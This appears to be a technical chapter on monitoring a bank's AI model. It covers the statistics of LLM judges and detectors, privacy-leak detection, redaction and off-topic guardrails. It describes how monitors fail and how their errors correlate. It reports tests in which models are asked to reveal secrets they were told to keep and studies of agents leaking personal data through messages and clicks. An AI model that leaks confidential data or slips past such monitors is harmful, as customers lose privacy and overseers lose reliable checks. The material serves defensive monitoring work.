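Even a correlation of 0.1 removes more than half of the precision. Correlations of about 0.4 occur between language models' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. That task is quite different from flagging prompts, so 0.39 isn't an estimate for the bank.

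Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would give a third. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

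*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models and a slightly different setup, in which a cheap classifier-like model passes the cases it is unsure of to an LLM judge. On the errors that one such model, Jev, made most confidently, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. Combining the two kinds of model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

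*Agentic Security* (2026) recommends a second stage that differs in substance from the first, such as a model from another provider, a different type of evidence or a fixed rule. For account numbers, the bank could look up each suspected number in its own customer records, a check that would share few of a language model's mistakes. The bank can also measure how much the two stages' errors overlap by giving the judge 500 of the first detector's known false alarms. If the errors are independent, the judge should flag about 10. If it flags 150, the bank should expect a precision nearer 22% than 81%.

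### From the flag rate to the true rate

A manager may care less about individual flags than about how common tax questions are. The flag rate is a poor answer, since 1.094% of prompts are flagged and only 0.1% are tax questions. But if the bank knows the detector's error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that gives (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 0.1%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

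The estimate is sensitive to small errors because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the actual false positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the same flag rate implies a true rate of 0.21%, which doubles the estimate. If it is 1.1%, the estimate is slightly negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, so the bank would estimate that there were no tax questions on a day with 1,000.

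To estimate the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 38,000 harmless prompts, and the estimated share of tax questions could still be anywhere between zero and 0.2%. The bank would do better to have them read 38,000 random prompts and count the tax questions. They would find about 38, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.13%. Lee and colleagues need only about 200 labels in one of their examples, but their target there is an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That may be good enough for a model's overall accuracy, but 10 percentage points is a hundred times the rate the bank wants to measure.

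It takes less work to label 1,000 of the flagged prompts. About 87 would be real tax questions, so the bank could estimate that 950 of the day's flags are real, give or take 190. Dividing by the recall of 95% gives 1,000 tax questions, give or take 200. This calculation doesn't use the false positive rate, but the bank still has to know the recall, which requires finding tax questions that the detector missed.

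Error rates can also change when the supplier updates the assistant's model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using outdated or borrowed rates causes an error proportional to 1/(recall − false positive rate), so the error is largest for weak judges. On biology questions, one judge's recall exceeded its false positive rate by 0.09 on one model's answers and by 0.38 on another's. Fiedler found that assuming the judge had the same error rates on both models could make the worse model look better, with apparent confidence.

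The correction can't help if a detector flags nothing, because recall and the false positive rate are then both zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering assistant whose automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. An LLM judge was scoring the conversations, but nobody had connected its scores to the check, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, and none of those notes changed the result.

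### What a clean sample shows

Suppose reviewers read n random prompts and find no problem. If the true rate of problems is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The upper limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" to estimate the highest plausible rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

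Ruling out a problem rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean prompts, meaning prompts with no problem. If a sample of 500 is clean, it rules out only rates above about 0.6%. When the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of that size will contain no problem 61% of the time. These limits apply separately to each group of customers, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If 2% of prompts are in Turkish, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them. Even if all 60 are clean, the bank can rule out only rates above 5% for those customers.

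The same arithmetic makes recall hard to measure. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 989,060 prompts that the first detector did not flag and find no tax question, up to 0.1% of the unflagged prompts, or about 989 a day, could still be tax questions. The detector caught 950, so its recall could be as low as 49%. To do much better, the bank needs a much larger sample, or it can search where misses are likely, such as among prompts that scored just below the limit. Reviewers will find more misses that way, but the bank can't use the rule of three to generalise from such a sample.

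Reviewers can also miss problems. If they miss one in five, the bank needs about 3,750 clean prompts, not 3,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about medical trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless someone looked for them carefully.

Finding no problems before or after a change doesn't show whether the change helped, either. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, which put an upper limit on each model's failure rate but didn't show whether further training had made failures rarer. If the bank rewrites its system prompt and reviewers find no violations in 3,000 exchanges before and 3,000 after, the violation rate may have fallen from 0.09% to 0.01%, or risen by as much.

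### When the traffic changes

The bank can also look for changes without saying in advance what it fears. For a table of applicants it could use the population stability index, but for text it compares embeddings from a reference period with new ones. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k, a function that returns a value near 1 for two embeddings that lie close together and near 0 for two that lie far apart:

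MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If prompts from the two periods resemble each other as much as prompts within each period do, the terms cancel and the result is about zero. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the analyst pools all the prompts, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates MMD² for each split. If the original value is above 95% of the shuffled ones, it counts as drift.

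Another test is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, then try it on prompts held back from training. If nothing has changed, the classifier will get about half right, as it would by guessing. A reviewer can also read the prompts it most confidently labels as new to see what changed.

Both tests respond to the size of a change, not to its harm. For simplicity, suppose that two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise, and that general account questions make up the rest of the traffic.

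| Change in traffic | MMD² | Best possible classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Card questions rise from 50% to 60% after an app update | 0.02 | 55% |
| Tax questions rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.000002 | 50.05% |

The harmless change produces an MMD² 10,000 times as large. With 10,000 prompts from each period, chance gives values around 0.0001, so the extra tax questions would be indistinguishable from random variation. The classifier would need an accuracy of about 50.8% on 10,000 held-back prompts before the bank could rule out chance. As with any baseline, a problem already present in the reference period would not show up.

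In an early experiment on text, *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) compared samples of 5,000 reviews with a reference set that was half positive, and found little drift until the share of positive reviews moved well away from 50%. New wording can also cause an alarm, and *DetAIL* (2022) notes that real drift is hard to tell from rephrasing. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), tests found a significant but "not worrisome" shift in the supposedly random split of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

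For a known problem, charting the detector's daily flags is more useful. If tax questions doubled, flags would rise from 10,940 to 11,880, while the count normally varies by only about 100 by chance. But flags would rise just as much if the false positive rate went from 1% to 1.09%, so someone still has to read a sample before the bank attributes the rise to its customers or its assistant.

### Many tests at once

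Suppose the bank runs five detectors and tests daily whether each detector's flag rate is unusually high in each of 20 customer groups. That is 100 tests a day. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bank should expect five false alarms a day even when nothing is wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.6%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests each one must reach 0.05%. This makes real problems harder to find. For example, if a group sends 10,000 prompts a day and the detector's true flag rate rises from its normal 1% to 1.25%, an uncorrected test catches the rise on about 78% of days and a corrected one on about 24%, which cuts the recall of the alerts by more than two thirds.

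Holm's method recovers a little of this. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 100, the next with 5% divided by 99, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It can still remove many results. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with LLM judges in 27 ways, eight differences were significant before Holm's correction and four after. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 27 tests, so some of the four that dropped out were probably real.

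A bank that can tolerate a few false alarms could use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alerts that are false, for example to 10%. Or it could investigate only alerts that recur the next day. If the two days are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls from 5 to 0.25, and the bank still catches the rise in the example 61% of the time, though a day late. This produces more false alarms than Bonferroni (0.05) but finds far more real problems. However, the days may not be independent, because a harmless cause such as a tax deadline can last all week and trigger the same false alarm every morning.

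## Detecting privacy leakage

Customers probably give a bank's assistant their account number more often than they ask it for tax advice, so false alarms are less of an obstacle to finding personal data. If 2% of the bank's 50,000 daily prompts contain an account number, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 900 correct flags and 49 false ones. The harder problems are recognising the information in every form people write it in and deciding whether it has reached someone who shouldn't have it.

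Information can leak through the assistant in four ways.

| Route | Example at the bank | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| A user types it in | Anna Brandt gives her account number; an employee pastes in a confidential loan file | On the prompt, before the model call |
| Retrieved documents bring it in | A search of old support tickets returns another customer's complaint | Between the search and the model call |
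| The reply reveals it | The assistant quotes another customer's balance, an email address from its training data, or its system prompt | On the reply, before delivery |
| The monitor stores or forwards it | A trace keeps Brandt's words, or an analytics script sends them to an outside company | On the way into each store and out of the bank's systems |

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that when an assistant chooses its own searches, nobody knows in advance which documents it will fetch. The bank therefore has to check access rights at every search, because showing a support ticket to anyone other than the customer who wrote it is a leak.

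Analytics code can also leak user data. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found 13 AI chat platforms that passed conversation titles or prompts to third-party trackers. On eight of them, the same tracking company also received the user's email address, and in at least six cases it could link the address to the title or prompt.

### Patterns, names and context words

Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines the three oldest detection methods. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a set of recognisers, each looking for one or more types of personal data using rules, a trained model or both.

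Presidio's pattern rules can run a checksum on each match, such as 16 digits in groups of four. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. A random number passes one time in ten, so the check removes about 90% of chance matches. It only works for numbers that have a check digit. Brandt's 40718825 gives a total of 38, so a detector that required the Luhn check would miss it.

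A checksum can also discard real disclosures, for example when a customer mistypes one digit of a card number or gives only the last four. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore built a detector at Cisco that flags anything the text presents as a card number and leaves validity checks to later software. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

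No pattern covers people's names, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model predicts which words refer to a person, place, organisation or date. In Brandt's prompt, it should mark "Anna Brandt" as a person. It may also mark "this year" as a date, which is no use to the bank. *SurrogateShield* (2026) found that only 51% of Presidio's date-of-birth flags were correct, because Presidio flags dates of every kind.

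Context words help with ambiguous matches. Microsoft notes that any nine-digit number could be a driver's licence number. In one of its sample logs, a card number starts with a score of 0.3 because the pattern is weak evidence, and ends at 1.0 after it passes validation and the tool finds the word "credit" nearby. The bank could similarly give any eight digits a score of 0.3, add 0.4 if "account" appears nearby, and flag scores above 0.5. That would catch Brandt's number and ignore 20261205 on its own, but it would wrongly flag "my account shows a payment on 20261205".

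Text full of numbers causes many false positives. In maths tutoring chats, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured a recall of 0.747 for Presidio but a precision of only 0.254, because Presidio mistook mathematics for identifiers. Bank chats are full of amounts, dates and reference numbers, so the bank should expect some of the same errors. Rules still work well for rigid formats. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a system that uses rules for card numbers and email addresses and a trained model for names. In the paper's own tests, the rules reached F1 scores of 95.5% for bank cards and 100% for email addresses. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

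### Detectors trained for personal data

A newer approach is to train one model to label personal data directly. OpenAI (2026) released such a model, Privacy Filter, in April with downloadable weights. It splits a text into tokens and gives each token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means ordinary text. For each of eight types of personal data, four more labels mark the beginning, inside or end of an item, or an item only one token long. Software then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels. For example, the end of a name can't directly follow ordinary text. If "Anna" and "Brandt" are single tokens, they should receive the labels for the beginning and end of a person's name, and the digits should be labeled as an account number.

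The model needs no list of context words, but it still depends on context. OpenAI measured this with three sets of about 1,200 invented English examples each: one with a clue such as "my landline number" before the value, one with a clue after it, and one with no clue.

| Type of data | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
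| Person's name | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Phone number | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Date | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Address | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| All eight types | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Brandt wrote "account" just before her number, which is the easiest case to detect. When the assistant asks for a phone number and the customer replies "442 222 47571", nothing in the reply shows what the number is, so the detector should read the assistant's question too. Unusual formats also reduce recall, to 0.63 when people insert extra spaces and 0.67 when they spell out digits. The model had particular difficulty when someone defined a code word for an account number early in a conversation and gave the number much later.

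Several other models have followed. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* is a smaller downloadable model that labels nine types of data and also scores how sensitive a whole conversation is. In principle, that score could respond to Brandt's account of her finances, which contains no identifiers. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) adapts GLiNER, a family of models that look for whatever types of data the user names. Hsu and Berlin plan to release their detector, which is less than a tenth the size of Privacy Filter. On the same graphics card, it processed a typical text in 20 milliseconds, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter, which matters if the check has to finish before the model call.

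### How the detectors compare

Developers often test a detector on text similar to its training data, so independent tests are more useful to a bank. Uppala (2026) tested the OpenAI Privacy Filter model on 32 datasets without training it further. A flag counted as correct only if it started and ended at exactly the right characters.

| Test text (English) | Precision | Recall | F1, names | F1, account numbers |
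|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic text (AI4Privacy) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Customer support (Kiji) | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Financial documents (Gretel) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Medical questions (SPY) | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The financial results are the most worrying for a bank. Uppala suggests that Privacy Filter detects formatted identifiers precisely but misses details in prose, such as employers' names. But its F1 for account numbers was 0.39, so if its precision was close to perfect, it found only about a quarter of them. Presidio did worse overall, with an F1 of 0.39 on the financial documents and 0.43 on customer support, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 for Privacy Filter.

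A bank can improve on this by training a model on its own labelled examples. An older open model, XLM-RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.68 after training on 500 labelled financial texts. Under Uppala's stated scoring rule for that model, a flag counts as correct even if it only partly overlaps the right text, so the advantage over Privacy Filter may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI also found that further training on 10% of the SPY training data raised Privacy Filter's token-level F1 from 0.55 to 0.96.

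Hsu and Berlin compared detectors at a fixed false positive rate, which makes their results easier to apply to live traffic. They ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them for each type of data. They then measured recall on two synthetic datasets. On AI4Privacy, their detector found 98% of card numbers, compared with 69% for NVIDIA's version of GLiNER and 57% for Fastino's. Privacy Filter found slightly more phone numbers than their detector on AI4Privacy (95% against 90%) but fewer on the other dataset (87% against nearly 100%).

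These figures use labels that a language model wrote following Hsu and Berlin's definitions. This favours their detector, which they trained on the same kind of labels. It still had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the datasets' original labels. However, neither dataset allowed a comparison on bank account numbers, so the bank would have to test detection of those itself. The 0.1% limit also applies to each type separately, so with twelve types, 50,000 harmless prompts a day could produce up to 600 false flags.

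General-purpose language models do better than specialised detectors on varied or incomplete data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. Counting any overlap with the right text as a match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.64, GPT-4.1 0.60, Privacy Filter 0.51, GLiNER 0.32 and Presidio 0.20. For partial identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, Claude's recall was 0.84 and Presidio's 0.02. For highly sensitive data, such as religion, health or date of birth, Claude's recall was 0.77 and Presidio's 0.07. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that the invented records may state such facts more plainly than real customers do.

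Detectors miss much more personal data in some languages than in others. Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 97% of card, social security and tax numbers in six European languages, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. In one of OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter's recall was 0.96 in English and 0.72 in Turkish, even with a clue before each value. A bank that used it to clean its logs might miss 28% of the personal data its Turkish-speaking customers type, compared with 4% for English speakers. *Meddies-PII* (2026) reports better results than Privacy Filter in all twelve languages it tested, though its scores were lower in Korean and Japanese than in the other languages.

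Uppala found an even sharper drop for people's names in encyclopedia-style text, from an F1 of 0.40 in English to 0.03 in Ukrainian. Many of the people in such text are probably public figures, whose names Privacy Filter is not supposed to flag. That might explain the low score in English, but not the much lower score in Ukrainian.

Scores also depend on what each dataset counts as personal data. AI4Privacy labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. When Hsu and Berlin switched from their labels to the original ones, recall for social security numbers fell from 92% to 24% with no change to the detector. Splunk says its monitoring product counts the last four digits of a card number as card data, but another product might not. *PIIBench* (2026) merged ten sources with different labels and measured an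 F1 of 0.14 for Presidio, the best of the systems it tested. The bank should therefore label a sample of its own prompts before comparing products.

### When a flow of information is wrong

None of these detectors can determine whether Brandt should have given the assistant her account number. Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is a widely used theory of when information is in the wrong place. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), it defines privacy as the flow of information in line with social norms. Five elements describe each flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the transmission principle).

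Brandt is the sender and the person concerned, the bank is the recipient, and the information is her account number and her rental loss. The transmission principle is that the bank will use this information in confidence to help her. If the bank passes her message to the company that runs the language model, the recipient changes, but most customers would probably accept this if a contract limited the company to producing an answer. If the company used the message to target advertising, it would break the transmission principle. A pattern rule cannot distinguish these cases because it finds the same eight digits in each.

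An LLM judge can take the setting into account if the bank describes it. According to *PrivacyFlow*, models tested on *CI-Bench*, a set of 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails, judged information flows much better when given the relevant norm. "Flag any privacy problem" is therefore a poor instruction. A better one would state that customers may give the bank their own account number, that the model's supplier should receive it only when the request requires it, and that the assistant may never reveal another customer's balance.

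Brandt's tax question doesn't need her name or account number, since she states the $900. A judge could recommend removing both and keeping the interest and the rental loss. *PII-Bench* (2026) tests this skill and finds that models are adequate at spotting personal data but much weaker at deciding which details a question requires, especially when several people appear in the text.

A model that can recognise a privacy violation may still commit one. *AgentCIScope* (2026) notes that *PrivaCI-Bench*, a test based on regulations and court cases, mainly measures recognition. Its scores are therefore more useful for choosing a judge than for predicting how the assistant will behave. *CI-Work* (2026) tests behaviour by giving office agents tasks that mix essential and sensitive information. The agents leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates, and generally leaked less to outsiders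 than to colleagues. GPT-5.2 both created the scenarios and scored the results, so these findings may reflect that model's assumptions about what is appropriate to share.

A monitor that reads only messages can also miss leaks. In another test that *PrivacyFlow* describes, web agents on shopping sites overshared through actions such as clicks five times as often as through written text. The bank's assistant could similarly leak data through the arguments it sends to outside tools, so the monitor has to read those too.

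### What remains after identifiers are gone

A few ordinary facts can together identify a customer. Suppose a bank with a million customers stores a conversation in which one of them mentions renting out an apartment, working as a vet and growing up in Norway. If these facts apply to one customer in 50, one in 1,000 and one in 100, and are independent, the expected number of customers who match all three by chance is 0.2. The writer is therefore probably the only customer who matches, but a detector for account numbers or email addresses would flag nothing.

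*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that a language model with web search could identify some scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published without names. The model compared the projects they described with published papers. It could often find the matching paper, which narrowed down the possible interviewees, sometimes to one person. Identifying details may also be spread over many messages. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues*, by Lee, Park and Son, proposes tracking these details across a conversation, since each may be harmless alone.

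Models can also infer traits that a user never mentions. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that, in the most extreme case, a model could correctly infer 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, most of the information about gender and country was already present in the first 5% of a user's history, so a bank couldn't prevent such inferences just by keeping shorter histories. The same model correctly identified none of the users aged 45 or over, and it mistook about half of the Pakistani users for people from elsewhere, often Americans or Britons.

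Writing habits and recurring topics can link a person's conversations. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, used embeddings to match anonymous conversations to earlier ones by known users. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a set of coding chats, and for up to 10% in WildChat. In both datasets, they also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who weren't among the known users. The coding result comes from only about 30 known users, who may have been identifiable by their projects. Rewriting the prompts in a neutral style and replacing names with placeholders made almost no difference.

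A bank can test for these risks by attacking a sample of its own redacted logs. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that infers attributes such as age and income from social media posts and cites the posts behind each guess. The tool guessed correctly 87% of the time on one synthetic benchmark and cited evidence for over 98% of its predictions. A bank with a similar tool could rewrite only the messages that reveal personal details about a customer. But the test also produces customer profiles, which the bank should delete once it has fixed the log.

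### Leaks in replies

The bank has an advantage in checking replies because it knows many of the secrets it wants to protect. It can check every account number in a reply against its records and block those the current customer has no right to see. It shouldn't block every number that belongs to someone else, since a list of Brandt's recent transfers legitimately contains the account numbers of people she paid. This method works for rare values. A balance of $900 may match thousands of customers, so that match alone is weak evidence of a leak.

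The list of secrets can also leak, so the monitor should store a scrambled version of each number, called a hash, and compare hashes. An ordinary hash isn't enough for eight-digit numbers, because an attacker could hash all 100 million possibilities and compare them with the stored hashes. The bank can prevent this by computing the hashes with a secret key that it stores separately.

Planted markers can reveal leaks that the bank would otherwise struggle to recognise. The bank puts a random string, such as 16 letters and digits, into its system prompt and a few fictitious customer records, and searches every reply for it. An accidental match is practically impossible. *MultiTrust* (2024), an early test of models that read images and text, placed similar fictional codes, passwords and card numbers in a chat history. It told the model to keep them private and then asked for them. To check for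 leaks through logs and trackers, the bank can send its assistant a message with a fictitious account number and then search its stores and outgoing web traffic for that number.

If the assistant repeats the rest of the system prompt but leaves out the marker, a search for the marker finds nothing. The bank should therefore also measure how much replies overlap with the prompt, for example by calculating the share of five-word sequences in a reply that also occur in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains "Do not give advice on how to treat income on a tax return" and the assistant tells Brandt, "I can't give advice on how to treat income on a tax return." Seven of the nine five-word sequences in the reply match, or 78%, although the bank wants the assistant to say this. The bank can reduce these false alarms by checking only for sentences it considers confidential. To detect paraphrases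 and translations, it can compare embeddings or ask an LLM judge. It can also use the overlap measure to check replies for text from other customers' records.

Leaks from training data are harder to confirm, because the bank usually can't search the text the supplier used. But it can use the trace to narrow down where an identifier came from. If an email address in a reply also appears in the customer's message, the model may have repeated it from there. If it appears in a retrieved document or tool result, the bank should check whether the customer had access to that source. If it appears nowhere in the trace, the model either learned it in training or made it up. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) tests for memorised data directly, using prompts with no clues, such as a plain request for personal email addresses.

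The monitor should also check any reasoning the model writes before its reply, at least if the bank stores it. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) puts known personal data in prompts and counts how much reappears in the reasoning and in the answer. An assistant could leave Brandt's account number out of its reply but still include it in its reasoning.

### Redaction, placeholders and processing on the device

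Once a detector has found personal data, the bank can delete it, replace it or keep it from leaving the customer's device.

| Method | What it protects | Effect on answers | Effect on later investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction: "account [REDACTED]" | The model's supplier and the log never receive the value | The assistant can't look up the account | Reviewers can't tell whether two messages concern the same account |
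| Consistent placeholder: "account [ACCOUNT_1]" | The same, as long as the table linking placeholders to values stays secret | Small if the application restores the value for tools and replies | Reviewers can follow one account through the log, and authorised staff can recover the number |
| Realistic substitute: "account 51930264" | The same, and a missed real value is harder to spot among the fakes | The text stays natural, but a false address or date can change the answer | Reviewers may mistake fake details for real ones |
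| Processing on the customer's device | The bank's servers and the supplier never receive what stays on the device | A smaller local model may answer less well | The bank can't read what it never received |

The first three methods depend on the detector. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that the detector put the same limit on recall for every replacement method in its experiments. If a conversation contains ten identifiers and the detector has a 95% chance of finding each one, it has only about a 60% chance of finding all ten, assuming independent errors.

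*SurrogateShield* replaces personal data with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. In a test on 1,124 queries, none of the labelled personal data reached the model's supplier and no substitute remained in a reply. However, the developers ran the test themselves, and it didn't measure whether unlabelled facts, such as Brandt's rental loss, leaked.

The best method for the bank depends on the task. Brandt's tax question makes sense without her account number, so redacting the number would remove nothing useful. If she asks for her balance, the application needs the number, and a placeholder lets it put the number back when it calls the bank's own systems. In its log, the bank could use new placeholders for each conversation. This would make it harder to build a profile of a customer, although someone may still be able to link the conversations by their style and topics.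 It would also make it harder for reviewers to notice one person spreading a harmful task over several conversations.

In September 2026, Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* described a commercial Mac app that checks files for sensitive content on the device before sending them to the cloud. It suggests what to keep on the computer and lets the user review the list first. Privacy Filter can also run on a laptop or in a web browser, so the bank could remove account numbers inside its own app and send the rest of the message to a larger model. The bank's app could report how many account numbers it removed, but the bank would need customers to volunteer some original messages to find out how many it missed.

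## Detecting scope violations

Eight digits after the word "account" are probably an account number, whichever application receives them. Whether a request is out of scope depends on the application too. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, therefore define off-topic detection as a function of two texts, the system prompt S and the user's prompt U:

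F(S, U) = 1 if U is irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in S, and 0 otherwise

The same request can then get different labels in different applications.

| Request | Bank's assistant | Tax-preparation company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I offset my interest against a rental loss?" | Out of scope | In scope |
| "How do I block a lost card?" | In scope | Out of scope |
| "What does my annual interest statement show?" | In scope | In scope |
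| "Write me a Python program." | Out of scope | Out of scope |

To check a reply R, the bank needs a function F(S, U, R) that takes all three texts as input, because the same prompt can produce either a permitted reply or a violation.

Developers of earlier chatbots faced a simpler version of this problem. Each chatbot had a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance, and a classifier assigned every message to one of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a test set of queries covering 150 intents, plus queries that fit none of them. Classifiers did well on the in-scope queries but struggled to recognise the others. Each classifier also worked only for the list of intents it was trained on, whereas a detector that takes S as an input can in principle serve many applications.

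### From topic lists to trained detectors

A deployer can start with a list of allowed and forbidden topics. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for researchers who submit protein structures to a public archive. Before the chatbot searches any documents, a language model labels the message as on-topic or off-topic. The list allows greetings and questions about submissions, validation reports and data formats, and it forbids sales pitches, job applications and spam. The system prompt tells the answering model to admit when the documents don't cover a question. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the filter. Spam is easy to tell from a question about protein structures, but Brandt's message would be harder to label because it matches both an allowed topic (savings interest) and a forbidden one (tax advice).

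A similarity threshold doesn't need a list. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that retrieves passages from its documents and rejects a query if the passages' average cosine similarity to it is below 0.3. A low score can also mean that the search picked poor passages, so a rejection doesn't prove that the question was off-topic. The threshold would also miss Brandt's tax question, because the search would find the bank's article on interest statements, which is similar enough to let the question through. Comparing her message with the system prompt wouldn't help either, because the prompt mentions tax advice in order to forbid it, which makes a tax question more similar to the prompt.

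Comparing a message with stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests can fail when the message is long. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a guardrail with 50 examples of each kind. One version, which compares a language model's internal states, ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 74% of the time when prompts were short. For prompts over 1,000 tokens, this fell to 55%, barely better than guessing. Adding a separate set of longer examples raised it to 72%. The test covered harmful content, not scope, but a bank should check whether its own scope detector still works when a customer pastes in a three-page letter.

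Chua and colleagues trained two kinds of model on pairs of system prompts and user prompts. A bi-encoder turns each prompt into a separate embedding, and further layers compare the two embeddings and produce a score. A cross-encoder processes both prompts as one sequence, so it can relate individual words in the request to individual words in the instructions. Both took about 0.03 seconds per pair on an older graphics card. The bi-encoder received at most 1,000 tokens, so if the bank's ban on tax advice came at the end of a long system prompt, the detector might not receive it.

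### The Singapore test

Chua and Khoo work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which wanted a detector before it had real user data. They used GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of prompts, about half of them off-topic, and tested several detection methods on 17,201 pairs.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between S and U | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
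| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cross-encoder without the extra training | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini asked to label the prompt | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between 0.59 and 0.99 somewhat overstates the benefit of training. Cosine similarity ranked a random off-topic prompt above a random on-topic one 89% of the time, so its low recall came partly from a strict threshold.

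The trained models did worse on outside data. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, the cross-encoder's F1 was 0.72 and the bi-encoder's was 0.83. The requests had no system prompts, so the researchers paired each with a random system prompt from their own data. Even a harmless request is probably off-topic for a randomly chosen application, so if the researchers counted flags on harmless requests as errors, some of those flags were correct. On three collections of mostly harmful requests, the bi-encoder caught 86% to 99% and the cross-encoder 74% to 83%. None of these tests measures how well the detectors find ordinary off-topic questions from real users.

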